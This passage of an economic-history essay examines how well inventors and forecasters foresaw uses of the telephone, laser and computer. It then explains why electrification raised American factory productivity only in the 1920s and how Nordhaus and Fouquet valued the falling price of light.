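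Rosenberg's lesson is that a technology's impact depends on someone recognising a human need, which takes imagination rather than engineering. But the need for broadcasting was already known. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* describes a service that Theodore Puskas set up in Hungary in 1893, which sent news, stock prices, reports of parliament, concerts and lectures down telephone lines and eventually had more than six thousand subscribers. For some years, people used the telephone to broadcast while Marconi sold radio for private messages, the reverse of their later main uses. Sarnoff's insight was to use radio to meet a need that others had already noticed.

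Seeing the right use for an invention may not be enough to win the market. RCA and Ampex, the American pioneers of the video recorder, thought of it mainly as equipment for television stations, though some American developers saw the larger market in homes. According to Rosenberg, the Japanese firms that won the market differed mainly in their confidence, backed by manufacturing experience, that they could make the machine cheap and good enough.

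### Uncertainty and ignorance

Most decisions about the future involve odds of some kind. A fire insurer does not know which houses will burn but knows roughly how many will. A company drilling for oil in a new region has much rougher odds, but it can still list the possible results and debate how likely each one is. Rosenberg thought that the people who assessed the early laser or computer had no probability distribution that was even slightly informative about its eventual uses, and he proposed calling their condition ignorance rather than uncertainty.

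People can only assign probabilities to outcomes they have thought of. Someone listing uses for the laser in 1960 might have included measurement and perhaps weapons. They would probably not have listed repairing a detached retina, playing music from a disc or printing a manuscript, and estimating the probabilities more carefully would not have added these uses to the list.

Rosenberg also points out that knowing the separate odds of two inventions is not enough when a use depends on both. Suppose a forecaster in the 1960s did have odds, and gave cheap, reliable lasers a 30 percent chance and clear enough glass fibre a 30 percent chance. Telephone calls by light require both, and the chance of getting both could be anything from 0 to 30 percent. It would be 9 percent if the two were independent, closer to 30 if success with one led engineers to hurry to complete the other, and close to zero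 if the same research money could pay for only one. Rosenberg saw little reason to believe that a well-defined best investment strategy exists in such a position.

A new technology can also turn out to be less valuable than expected, and Rosenberg describes two reasons. First, the old technology may improve under competition. Some of the greatest advances in wooden sailing ships came between 1850 and 1880, after iron steamships had appeared, and new machinery cut the crew a sailing ship needed by two-thirds. Interior gas lamps improved most just after Edison's bulb arrived, which helps to explain why gas lasted as long as it did. Second, a still newer technology may arrive. In the 1980s, optical fibre abruptly reduced the prospects of communication satellites.

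People can usually rule some things out, as the economic historian Joel Mokyr pointed out in his reply to the paper, and they can often tell which uses will come soon. The forecast that transistors would be used in hearing aids, for example, was modest but correct.

### Western Union and the market for five computers

Rosenberg acknowledges that his cases are anecdotes, and some are better supported than others. He repeats the story of Faraday and the tax on electricity, as well as two of the most popular stories about bad forecasts, one about Western Union and the other about Thomas Watson of IBM.

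Western Union, the dominant American telegraph company, is said to have turned down Bell's telephone patents for $100,000 in 1876. American Heritage calls this the worst decision in American business history, but Wolff, writing in IEEE Spectrum, found almost no evidence that it happened. He found no mention of the offer in Bell's private letters or in the letter books of William Orton, Western Union's president. The story rests on a 1913 recollection by Bell's assistant, Thomas Watson. Bell's secretary later reported that Bell used to tell a different version, in which he made the offer in person and the company showed him out when it learned that Hubbard was behind him.

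People often quote the story along with a committee report in which Western Union's experts call the idea of a telephone in every home "idiotic on the face of it". The report is almost certainly not genuine. It is unsigned and addresses Chauncey Depew as president of the company, an office he never held. Elon University notes on a web page of telephone predictions that some people think it apocryphal. IEEE's online history *Alexander Graham Bell* still quotes it as a Western Union document, although IEEE's own magazine exposed the report in 1976.

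Orton may well have refused an offer, but he had reasons other than a failure to foresee the telephone's uses. He detested Hubbard, and had told Bell in 1875 that Western Union would never take up a scheme that benefited Hubbard. He also had Edison working for him, and he expected the patents of Elisha Gray, Bell's rival, to prevail. Depew's memoir is consistent with this. Depew recalls that Hubbard offered him a sixth of the telephone business for $10,000, and that Orton talked him out of it. Orton told him that the telephone was a toy, and that if it had any merit Western Union would take it away from Bell.

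Whatever Orton believed in 1876, he had changed course by December 1877 and set up his own telephone company, with a better transmitter by Edison.

Western Union did leave the telephone business in 1879, and Rosenberg counts this against it too. According to Wolff, the company settled with Bell to protect its telegraph monopoly, which the financier Jay Gould was attacking. In return for withdrawing, it received a fifth of Bell's telephone rental royalties for 17 years, which came to nearly $7 million. It probably sold too cheaply, but it knew the telephone business had value.

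The quotation about computers is less reliable. *Calibrated Forecasts*, a web page that collects such remarks, quotes Watson, the head of IBM, as saying in 1943 that there was a world market for "maybe five computers". It gives no source, and nobody seems to have found one from the time. ENIAC was still unfinished in 1943, so there was hardly a market to forecast. IBM's archivists have suggested that the line grew out of a 1953 shareholders' meeting, where Watson's son said that the company had expected five orders for one particular machine and received 18. If that is the origin, a remark about orders exceeding expectations later became a forecast of very low demand.

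Rosenberg doesn't use the quotation. Relying on the computer historian Paul Ceruzzi, he writes that Watson rejected the idea of a large market, and that the prevailing view before 1950 was that a few computers would satisfy world demand. The claim about the prevailing view is the one worth keeping, and it doesn't depend on blaming one person.

### How well people forecast the telephone

A collection of famous mistakes can't show how often people got things right. To find that out, someone has to gather forecasts before checking how they turned out. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool did this in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), which covers forecasts from the telephone's invention up to the Second World War.

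Some early predictions about the telephone were very good. In March 1878, when a telephone worked over about 20 miles, Bell told a group of English investors that wires would one day connect telephone companies' head offices in different cities, so that people in distant parts of a country could talk. A line across the American continent opened in 1915. Also in 1878, the journalist Kate Field, who knew Bell, predicted that people hundreds of miles apart would see each other as they talked. In 1891, Carty wrote that telephony without wires was an interesting possibility.

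Pool was most impressed by Bell, Hubbard and the manager Theodore Vail, who built the business, and credited them with a "remarkable record of prescience". He thought they did well because they considered the technology and the market together, as they had to when raising money and setting prices. They also had an advantage over newspaper columnists because they could make their forecasts come true, for example by running the company that built the long-distance network they had predicted.

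The historian Richard John (2005), in *Telephomania*, a study of the early telephone companies, considers this picture too flattering and triumphalist, meaning that it adopts the viewpoint of the men who came to run AT&T. Bell had no part in organising AT&T. Hubbard, supposedly one of the visionaries, doubted the commercial future of long-distance calls. In 1889 he told the head of the Bell company that most telephone traffic would stay regional for the foreseeable future, since three-quarters of mail and telegraph traffic moved within about 100 miles of a commercial centre.

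I think Hubbard's judgment holds up rather well. As late as 1941, by John's figures, 98 percent of American calls began and ended in the same state. Hubbard also warned in 1884 that high rates were making the company enemies who would matter when its patents ran out, and rivals did appear after 1894. He had promoted street railways, gas companies and waterworks, and he reasoned from how people used those and the post. This supports Pool's explanation of good forecasting but undermines his list of prophets, because Hubbard's knowledge of the market made him doubt the grandest part of the vision.

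Knowing the market doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. William Preece, who also called the divided electric light a will-o'-the-wisp, said in 1878 that Britain had less need of telephones than America because it had "a superabundance of messengers, errand boys". His reasoning was sound for Britain at the time, but it assumed that errand boys' wages would stay low.

Forecasts of what the telephone would do to society were much worse, and many of them contradict one another. Elon University's list of forecasts from Pool's book includes claims that the telephone would help the police and that it would help criminals. The claim that it would defeat crime came from journalists and reformers, not from people who knew policing or telephones. Rayman's essay on the early debate reports an 1881 prediction in *Scientific American* that the telephone would create a "kinship of humanity", and a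 theory that the wires carried germs. Some people thought the telephone would empty the centres of cities, while others thought it made skyscrapers possible. Carty, whose views on wireless were sensible, expected a world telephone system to bring peace on earth.

Most of these predictions are hard to judge right or wrong even now. According to Rayman's summary of *America Calling* (1992), the sociologist Claude Fischer found that nobody could prove the telephone had caused any of the great social changes claimed for it, and concluded that Americans had used it to pursue their existing ways of life more vigorously. Pool had already made a similar point when he wrote that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction".

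*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself, as with the telephone. Wise also found that technical expertise helped very little. This is compatible with Pool's account, in which the best forecasters had technical knowledge but also had to think about money and customers.

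*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) gives a more hopeful result. It checked forecasts made in 1967 and found that about 80 percent of those on computers and communication proved correct, against less than half in every other field. Albright argues that this was because the falling cost and rising power of computing already formed a long, steady trend by 1967, which forecasters could extend. This limits Rosenberg's pessimism, because such a trend gives a forecaster some idea of what a machine will cost in thirty years and so removes much of the difficulty with primitive first versions. But there was no trend to extend in the late 1940s, when the world had only a few computers, or for the electric light in 1880. The nearest thing to one for the electric light was the series of prices Edison had promised, which were rising.

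## Why did electricity take forty years to raise factory productivity?

Factories could buy electric motors almost as soon as households could buy electric light. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traces the change through engineers' reports of the time and thinks an American factory first drove machinery with a motor in 1883, the year after Pearl Street opened. But American factory productivity did not jump until the 1920s. In the table, the second column gives the share of power for factory machinery that came from electric motors, and the productivity columns set 1879 at 100.

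| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | about 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

The 1889 share comes from David's (2000) *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, and the other figures are Devine's. Between 1909 and 1919 the electric share more than doubled, but output per hour rose by only 12 percent. Output per hour then rose by 72 percent over the next ten years.

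Paul David, trying to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity, argued in 1990 that new power sources raise productivity fully only after people reorganise production around them. Manufacturers first used the electric motor as a substitute for the steam engine, and the large gains came when they redesigned their factories to suit it.

### A factory built around a shaft

In a steam-driven factory, one engine usually powered all the machines. It turned iron or steel "line shafts", about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected the line shafts to shorter shafts, and more belts ran from those down to the machines. Belts reached the upper floors through holes in the ceiling. Fire could spread through these holes, so some owners built costly towers to enclose the belts.

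The shafts turned from morning until night, however few machines were working. Estimates of the power needed to turn them ranged from a third to three-quarters of the engine's output. A large plant had thousands of drip oilers, which the machine operators had to fill and adjust every day. When a line shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. Every extra foot of shafting wasted power, so owners had a reason to pack the machines close together. The building also had to be strong enough to hold up the ironwork. A casting that needed drilling, then grinding, then drilling again had to go to wherever those machines stood, and the overhead belts left no room for a crane to carry it.

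### Motors on the old shafts

The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895 a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, ran 1,200 looms from one motor and 500 from another, with current from a dam upriver. The mill gained cheap water power from a distance, but the weaving floor worked as before. A shoe factory in Maine was still using a motor to drive shafts and belts in 1962.

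In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding proposed dividing a factory's machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement engineers called group drive. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, probably the first to use it on a large scale, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet each. A manager could stop one department while the rest kept going, or run one at night without turning every shaft in the plant. Shops could also stand at any angle to one another. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings, which would have been very awkward to drive by belt from a single engine.

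Group drive typically cut a plant's coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so even the best case lowered total costs by less than one percent. Fuel savings alone gave owners little reason to switch quickly.

### A motor on every machine

The last step was unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. In the 1890s most engineers advised against it for all but the largest machines. A lathe draws full power only part of the time, so one motor driving ten lathes can be sized for their average load plus a margin, while ten separate motors must each be able to handle a lathe's peak load. Unit drive often required five to seven times as much total motor capacity as shared motors did, and the equipment usually cost somewhat more.

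For that money the owner got a factory without shafts. The roof no longer had to carry them, so the building could be lighter and cheaper. Power ran through wires, which made it practical to spread the factory over a single storey. Managers could arrange machines in the order of production and later move one without disturbing the others. Cranes could travel overhead, and workers could take portable tools to a heavy workpiece instead of hauling it to the tools. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without adding floor area.

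In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarised manufacturers' reports and put the usual gain in output from electric drive at 20 or 30 percent or more, with the same floor space, machinery and workers. This was far more than any saving on coal. S. M. Vauclain of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

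Group drive had delivered part of this, and some factories, including Henry Ford's Highland Park plant, where the assembly line matured, used both systems. But as long as a shaft hung over each group of machines, the building had to support it, the machines had to line up with it, and cranes could not pass. The light single-storey factory with a continuous flow of materials needed unit drive.

### Why owners kept their steam plants

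An owner who understood all this in 1905 could still have been right to keep a working steam plant. Suppose a steam mill cost $100,000 a year to run, half of it in wages. A new electric mill making the same goods would cut wages to $35,000, and so total running costs to $85,000, but it would cost $200,000 to build. If interest and wear came to 10 percent of that each year, the new mill would cost $105,000 a year, $5,000 more than the old one. The money already spent on the old mill does not count, because it is gone either way. Someone without a mill would have to pay for a building and machines for either kind, and would choose electricity.

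Utilities had less success selling power to firms that already generated their own electricity than to firms putting up new buildings, because few manufacturers would write off equipment early. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the slow pace of electrification before the 1920s largely to this reluctance.

Firms eager to convert also had trouble finding suitable machines. In 1901 few machine tools came ready to take a motor. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 percent of their products, and the engineer F. B. Duncan was calling for "a complete re-design" of the rest. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend.

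There was also little power to buy at first. In 1909, 64 percent of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity that the factories generated themselves, which many small firms could not afford to do. Alternating current and the steam turbine then made large central stations economical, and by 1919 utilities supplied 57 percent of the capacity. Customers also needed advice, and in 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and to plan and install them without charge. Even specialists could not always say whether group or unit drive was better. As late as 1926, F. H. Penney of General Electric thought the choice difficult unless one knew all the operating conditions.

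Simple arithmetic added to the delay. Between 1899 and 1904 the electric share of factory power rose from about 5 percent to 11 percent. Electric drive had more than doubled its share, but 89 percent of the power still came from something else. David showed that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it has passed the halfway mark. Suppose that a new method makes the same goods with a fraction c fewer inputs, and that D is the share of output that firms make with it. The average input per unit of output is then 1 − c × D, and productivity grows at the rate

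c × (yearly rise in D) / (1 − c × D).

If D follows the usual S-shaped curve, it rises fastest at one half, so the top of the fraction is largest there. The bottom shrinks as D grows, so the fraction as a whole peaks later. On a logistic curve, a method that saves a fifth of the inputs raises productivity fastest when D is about 53 percent, and one that saves half of them when D is about 59 percent. American factories passed 50 percent shortly before 1919.

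### The surge of the 1920s

Economists usually measure the surge by total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. According to David and Wright, it grew in American manufacturing by less than 1 percent a year for some three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. According to figures Devine uses, factories raised output by 64 percent in those ten years while using 5 percent fewer hours of work and 8 percent more capital.

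Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups in the 1920s. The exception was transport equipment, which had already grown unusually fast in the previous decade. David and Wright use the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between "yeast", productivity growth that lifts all industries together, and "mushrooms", growth that appears in scattered industries. The 1920s look like yeast, which suggests a common cause. Electricity is a good candidate, since its share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80 percent in the same years, and the industries that electrified most tended to gain most in output per unit of capital.

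But electric motors probably do not account for the whole surge. If every factory in the country had gone from shafts to unit drive during the decade, and each had gained the 30 percent that Crocker reported, productivity would have risen by 30 percent, but it rose by 76 percent. The gain from electrification could have been more than 30 percent, since a new plant could do better than an old one with new motors. It could also have been less, because many factories had electrified before 1919, and Crocker's reports came from firms that had chosen to convert and were pleased with the result.

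David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation. Another cause was the price of electricity. Around the First World War, large regional utilities, regulated by states rather than towns, attracted investment and linked up their networks. According to David, the real price of electricity fell by only 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, but by 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920.

The other was the price of labour. More than a million Europeans a year had been arriving in the decade before 1914. The war stopped them, and Congress then kept most of them out with laws in the early 1920s. After 1920 industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to general prices, than ten years earlier. If wages rise by 60 percent in the example of the two mills, the steam mill costs $130,000 a year to run and the electric one $106,000, or $126,000 with the cost of building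 it. The wage rise alone makes it worth replacing the steam mill, which the owner was previously right to keep.

Expensive labour did more than push firms to buy machines. David and Wright found that industries with faster growth in output per worker also tended to have faster growth in output per unit of capital. If firms had only been replacing workers with equipment, those industries should have had the slowest growth in output per unit of capital. They think that electrified plants, which were vulnerable to disruption, made steady workers more valuable, and that employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping people longer.

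It is less clear whether workers gained more say over their work. BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* contrasts old factories, where the steam engine set the pace, with new ones where workers could set it. This was true for a worker whose lathe had its own speed control. But the new layouts also suited Ford's assembly line, and a history of the European economy that David and Wright cite describes the reorganisation there as closer control over the pace of work.

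The economist Richard Langlois prefers another common cause. In a 2023 passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), he notes that productivity growth was spread widely across sectors, and suggests that America's tolerance for "creative destruction", the replacement of old firms and methods by new ones, may explain it better than electricity or the car. David and Wright use the same broad growth as evidence for electrification. The link between electrification and output per unit of capital, industry by industry, favours their explanation, but a country that let old plants close would also have electrified faster.

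### Britain and other followers

Britain also electrified its factories, but its productivity grew more slowly than America's. Its manufacturing productivity, again counting labour and capital together, grew by 0.6 percent a year from 1873 to 1913 and by 1.9 percent from 1924 to 1937, compared with 5.3 percent in America in the 1920s. Parliament did not create the Central Electricity Board, which built the national grid, until 1926. Most of the grid was built between 1929 and 1933, and British productivity grew faster after 1929 than before, which is what we would expect if cheap power helped.

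David and Wright attribute the difference between the United States and Britain to American managers' long experience of high wages and to American high schools, whose graduates could follow instructions and adapt to new routines. In Britain the old apprenticeships were declining and little had taken their place. Wage growth cannot explain the difference, because real labour costs in manufacturing rose roughly 4.5 percent a year in both countries between 1913 and 1924.

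Japan had fewer steam plants than America, so it is a useful test of whether old equipment slowed the switch to electricity. Small motors let Japanese workshops go straight from hand looms to power looms, and by 1930 Japan had switched to electric power more completely than America had. This is what one would expect if working steam plants had held American owners back.

Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, doubt that the American pattern was general. They measured electricity use per factory worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. The last four followed similar paths of electrification, but their productivity growth differed. In Britain and Japan it picked up gradually throughout the interwar period. In France it was fast in the 1920s and stalled in the 1930s, and in Germany the improvement was too small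 to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation.

They also dispute David and Wright's claim that electric power had spread about as far in British factories as in American ones by the end of the 1930s. By their measure, Britain in the mid-1930s had reached only the American level of 1920. Both claims could be right, since a factory can run entirely on electric motors and still use little electricity. British factories had a reason to use less, because they paid about 50 percent more for electricity than American ones.

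Their closest test compares 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. The correlation between growth in electricity use per worker and growth in output per worker was 0.22, so growth in electricity use accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in productivity growth between industries. This is evidence against a simple rule that more electricity means more output. It is weaker evidence against David's account, because five years during a slump is a short time to judge a change that took decades, and the benefits of a better factory layout need not rise with electricity use.

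### The J-curve

The slow spread of unit drive explains why the gains took so long, but some economists expect productivity to look worse before it improves. In 2021 Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve and attributed it to the unmeasured investment that general-purpose technologies need, such as redesigning work and training staff.

Suppose a firm can make 100 units of output a year, but diverts the capacity to make 5 of them into reorganising. It sells 95 units with the same workers and machines as before, so it looks 5 percent less productive. But it has also produced 5 units' worth of plans and training, which nobody records. After four years it has built up 20 units of this hidden capital. The reorganisation is then complete and the firm sells 110 units, so it looks 10 percent more productive than at the start, which overstates the gain. If a normal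 return on capital is 15 percent a year, 3 of the 10 extra units are the return on the hidden capital, and the real gain is about 7. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs above its old level, roughly in the shape of a J.

The size of the dip in productivity depends on how much effort firms divert to reorganisation, and productivity may not rise afterwards. A firm that spent the same effort on a reorganisation that failed would have the same productivity in the first four years.

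Productivity growth in American factories may have slowed at first because learning to use electricity diverted resources. David and Wright list this among the possible causes of an early slowdown, and think that nearly all the causes on their list were at work during electrification. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, date the electrification era from 1894 to 1930 and find that American productivity growth tended to be lower in that era, and in the later era of information technology, than at other times.

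In Devine's figures, however, output per unit of capital had already fallen by 30 percent between 1879 and 1899, when electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of factory power. Most of the decline before 1919 therefore came too early for electricity to have caused it. Some of the rest may have come from factories adding motors while keeping their old shafts, but that is visible spending on equipment, and the J-curve is about hidden spending. There is good evidence of a long delay in factories, but not of an early dip caused by electricity.

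### Patents, Sweden and steam

In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas questioned more directly whether electricity was a general-purpose technology. They tested it against the criteria using patents held by publicly traded companies in the 1920s and, as Petralia (2018) reports, rejected the idea. One of their measures was how later patents cited electrical inventions compared with inventions in other industries, since a technology that prompts further invention everywhere should be cited widely. Petralia concludes more cautiously from this and similar studies that either no technology fits the theory or patents are a poor way to find one that does.

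*In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) disagreed, arguing that productivity effects need other methods. It used Swedish data to show that electrification clearly raised energy productivity, meaning output per unit of energy, in the broad branches of industry that used electricity for several purposes. This shows that electricity did more than replace another power source, though energy was a small part of factory costs. The patent test misses much of what factories gained, because those gains came from rearranging machines and putting up lighter buildings, changes that managers seldom patented.

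Steam took even longer than electricity to raise productivity. Thomas Newcomen built his engine at Dudley Castle in 1712, more than a century before the gains that Nicholas Crafts dates to after 1830. In 1870, two-thirds of British steam power was still in coal mining, cotton textiles and metal manufacture, according to work by Crafts and Terence Mills that Ristuccia and Solomou cite.

Electricity was delayed by the need for new factories, while steam had been delayed mainly by the need for better engines. Devine notes that mills which changed from water to steam did not have to reorganise the factory floor, because the new engine could turn the old shafts. They chose steam for its cost and because it freed them from rivers and seasons. Better engines came with high-pressure designs and, in the 1840s and 1850s, with compounding, which uses the same steam more than once.

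Steam spread so gradually that it never produced a surge in productivity. The economic historian Alexander Field compared eleven published lists of general-purpose technologies and found that only steam, electricity and information technology were on all of them. A long delay followed by a surge therefore has few undisputed historical examples, and the best one is American factories in the 1920s, when power was getting cheaper and labour more expensive.

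## How much was the change from candles to electric light worth?

The factory figures count only goods that firms sold. They leave out much of what electric light gave people, such as evenings at home bright enough to read or sew by, which is harder to price. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, tried to price it in the 1990s.

### The price of light

The price of one kind of lamp can't show how much cheaper light has become, because people moved from candles to kerosene, gas and bulbs. Statisticians usually handle such a change by pricing the old and new goods in the same month and treating the whole price difference as a difference in quality. Suppose an evening's light costs 10 cents from candles and 1 cent from a bulb. The index follows candle prices until the changeover and bulb prices afterwards, so it never records the drop from 10 cents to 1. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996),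 in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, describe this practice in the American consumer price index. New goods also entered the index late. Cars were added in 1935. Video recorders were added in 1987, about a decade after they began selling in volume.

Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, measured the price of light rather than the price of lamps. He chose lighting because people want the same service from it, illumination, whether it comes from a wick or a filament. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he took some of the measurements himself, using a light meter to record the light from 9 kilograms of burning wood and from a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil.

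He first finds how much light a lamp gives per unit of energy. He then divides the price of the energy by that efficiency to get the money price of light, and divides the money price by an hourly wage to get the hours of work needed to buy it. The table applies these steps to 1,000 lumen-hours, about what one candle gives in 77 hours.

| Step | Tallow candle, 1800 | Compact fluorescent lamp, 1992 |
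|---|---|---|
| Lumens per watt | about 0.075 | 68.3 |
| Energy for 1,000 lumen-hours | about 13 kWh | 0.0146 kWh |
| Money price | about 36 cents | about 0.12 cents |
| Hourly wage | about 7 cents | about $10 |
| Work needed | 5.4 hours | 0.00012 hours (0.4 seconds) |

The hours of work and the lamp's efficiency are Nordhaus's figures, as reported by Human Progress, a website on long-run trends. The 1992 price is calculated from an electricity price of about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The 1800 price of 36 cents is 300 times the 1992 price, because Nordhaus found that the money price had fallen by that factor. The wages are calculated from the other rows.

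The hours of work needed to buy a given amount of light fell 45,000-fold. Lamps became only about 900 times as efficient, though CORE Econ's textbook unit *The continuous technological revolution* describes the whole fall as a gain in efficiency. The remaining factor of 50 came from wages, which rose about 150-fold while the money price of energy roughly tripled. Many technologies besides lamps helped to raise wages, so better lamps explain only part of the fall.

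The calculation also leaves out the cost of the lamp. If a compact fluorescent cost $15 and gave 900 lumens for 10,000 hours, the lamp would add about 0.17 cents per 1,000 lumen-hours, which is more than the electricity costs. Even so, the money price of light would have fallen more than a hundredfold.

A conventional price index built from the same history would have risen three- to fivefold since 1800, while the true price fell to one three-hundredth of its 1800 level. Together, these changes give Nordhaus's best-known result, that conventional indexes overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

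### From light to everything else

If the index was this inaccurate for light, it may have been inaccurate for other things too. Nordhaus sorted what people buy into three groups according to how much technology had changed them, from food eaten at home to goods like transport and medical care, and guessed a yearly error for each. Official data showed American real wages rising 13-fold between 1800 and 1992. Correcting for his low estimate of the error raised that to 40-fold, and correcting for his high estimate raised it to 190-fold.

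Charles Hulten, an economist at the University of Maryland, replied by working backwards from 1991, when the average American had a disposable income of about $17,200. If official statistics are right, the average in 1800 was $1,300 in 1991 dollars. Nordhaus's low estimate makes it $430 and his high estimate $90, or 25 cents a day. People couldn't have survived on what 25 cents a day bought in 1991, so something is wrong with the high estimate or with what it is supposed to mean.

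Small errors cause the same trouble if they last long enough. In 1996 an official commission estimated that the consumer price index overstated inflation by 0.6 percentage points a year because it missed improvements in quality. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, calculated that if all prices had carried that bias since 1774, estimated income per head in that year would fall from $765 to $202 in 1992 dollars, a figure he called "dubiously small".

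Part of the explanation is that light is an extreme case. Bresnahan and Gordon imagine someone with $1,000 to spend from either the 1893 Sears catalogue or the 1993 one. Most people would want to spend the first few hundred dollars at 1893 prices, when steak cost 50 cents a pound, and the rest on things that did not exist in 1893. The official index shows prices rising more than tenfold over the century, and Bresnahan and Gordon guess that most people would choose a multiple of three, five or seven. That is a large error, but far smaller than the factor of 900 for light.

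Costa (2001) notes that in Nordhaus's estimates the price of light changed most between 1860 and 1950, and that studies of particular goods suggest price indexes may have been more biased before the 1950s than after. That earlier period covers kerosene and almost the whole spread of electric light, so the output statistics may be least reliable for the years that matter most here.

### What buyers gained

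The 45,000-fold fall in the price of light did not make people 45,000 times better off, because they had bought little light when it was expensive. In 1800, lighting a room for three hours as brightly as a 100-watt bulb does would have taken 26 hours of work, so hardly anyone did it. Spending on light in nineteenth-century Britain came to about 2 percent of GDP. If light had become free and people had used no more of it, they would have saved that 2 percent. Any further gain had to come from the extra light they used once it was cheap.

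Consumer surplus includes both parts. To calculate it, economists draw a demand curve, which shows the most that people would pay for each additional unit, and measure the area between the curve and the price. The economist Roger Fouquet did this for British lighting over two centuries. The hard part is the top of the demand curve, because nobody today pays 1830 prices, so no one can observe how much light they would buy at them. Fouquet (2017), in *Consumer Surplus from Energy Transitions*, used the past to fill in the gap:

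1. The price in a given year shows what the last unit of light people bought was worth to them. In 1830 a million lumen-hours of gaslight cost £2,700 in the money of 2000, and in 1920 it cost £40.
2. Each of these values is then raised as incomes grow. If income rises by 2 percent and the income elasticity of demand (the percentage rise in demand for each 1 percent rise in income) is 4, the value rises by 8 percent.
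3. The adjusted points from earlier years, when people used little light at high prices, form the upper part of a later year's demand curve.
4. The area above the price, added up over all households and divided by GDP, is the consumer surplus.

By this method, the consumer surplus from candlelight was worth 1 percent of GDP in 1800, from gaslight 10 percent in 1900 and from electric light 13 percent in 1950. In 2010 the average person would have paid about £1,300 a year more than they did, in 2000 prices, to keep the light they used.

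Much of the gain seems to have come before the electric bulb. Fouquet estimates that the surplus from all lighting had already reached about 12 percent of GDP in the 1870s, before Edison had a working lamp. It then rose slowly towards 15 percent until the 1930s and declined afterwards, because people who already have plenty of light gain little from more. A 1950 household with only gas light would have lost some of its surplus but probably not most of it, because gas could have supplied the first tenth of the light it used. Fouquet finds that the first tenth of use provides 80 percent of the surplus from transport, and that the proportions for light are similar.

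The second step is the most doubtful. An income elasticity measures how much more light people buy at a given price as their income rises, but Fouquet uses it to measure how much more they would pay for a given amount of light. The two are equal only if the price elasticity is 1. His peak values are an income elasticity of 4 and a price elasticity of about 1.5. With these values, willingness to pay should rise by about 2.7 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. His figures for the late nineteenth century may therefore be too high.

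Fouquet warns that the method assumes tastes and all other prices stay constant, which is unlikely over 150 years. He could check only his result for cars against another study. He estimates their surplus in 1923 at 1.6 percent of GDP, compared with 1.8 percent in the other study.

### A demand curve drawn in 1880

Suppose an economist in 1880 had tried to make this calculation in advance by asking every household in a town what it would pay for electric current. The households would have thought of lamps. Say a typical household would pay 10 cents for the first unit in a week, 9 for the second, and so on down to nothing. At a price of 2 cents it would buy 8 units, and its surplus would be half of 8 × 8, or 32 cents a week.

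Fifty years later the same house has a radio, an iron and a refrigerator. The first unit is worth 30 cents, and the demand curve falls by a cent a unit, as before. At the same price of 2 cents, the household buys 28 units, and its surplus is half of 28 × 28 cents, or $3.92. That is twelve times the earlier surplus, though neither the current nor its price has changed. The economist of 1880 would have measured the first curve correctly, but the second depended on appliances that nobody had made yet.

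Bresnahan and Gordon draw the same pair of curves for the car, before and after roads, petrol stations and suburbs. Air conditioning shows how long the second curve can take to form. According to their summary of Walter Oi's work, the basic patent dates from 1906, cinemas began installing air conditioning in 1922, and room units reached a mass market only in the early 1950s. An estimate of the value of electricity made in 1920 would also have missed the value of air conditioning.

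Drawing the curve today has the opposite fault. Bresnahan and Gordon note that a suburban household would be badly off without a car partly because its suburb grew up around cars. Its members' great-grandparents could walk to the shops and may not have felt the need for one. Similarly, people who have built their evenings around cheap light would pay a great deal to keep it, but someone in 1800 who had never had such evenings might have paid much less to gain them. This may be part of the problem with the income of $90 a year, which values life in 1800 by the tastes of 1991.

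### Railways and the limits of hindsight

Economists can disagree widely about a technology's worth even long after it has matured, as they have about the American railway network of the nineteenth century.

In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated what it would have cost to move the rail freight of 1890 by canal, river and wagon instead. He called the extra cost the "social saving" of the railways and found that it was only a few percent of national output.

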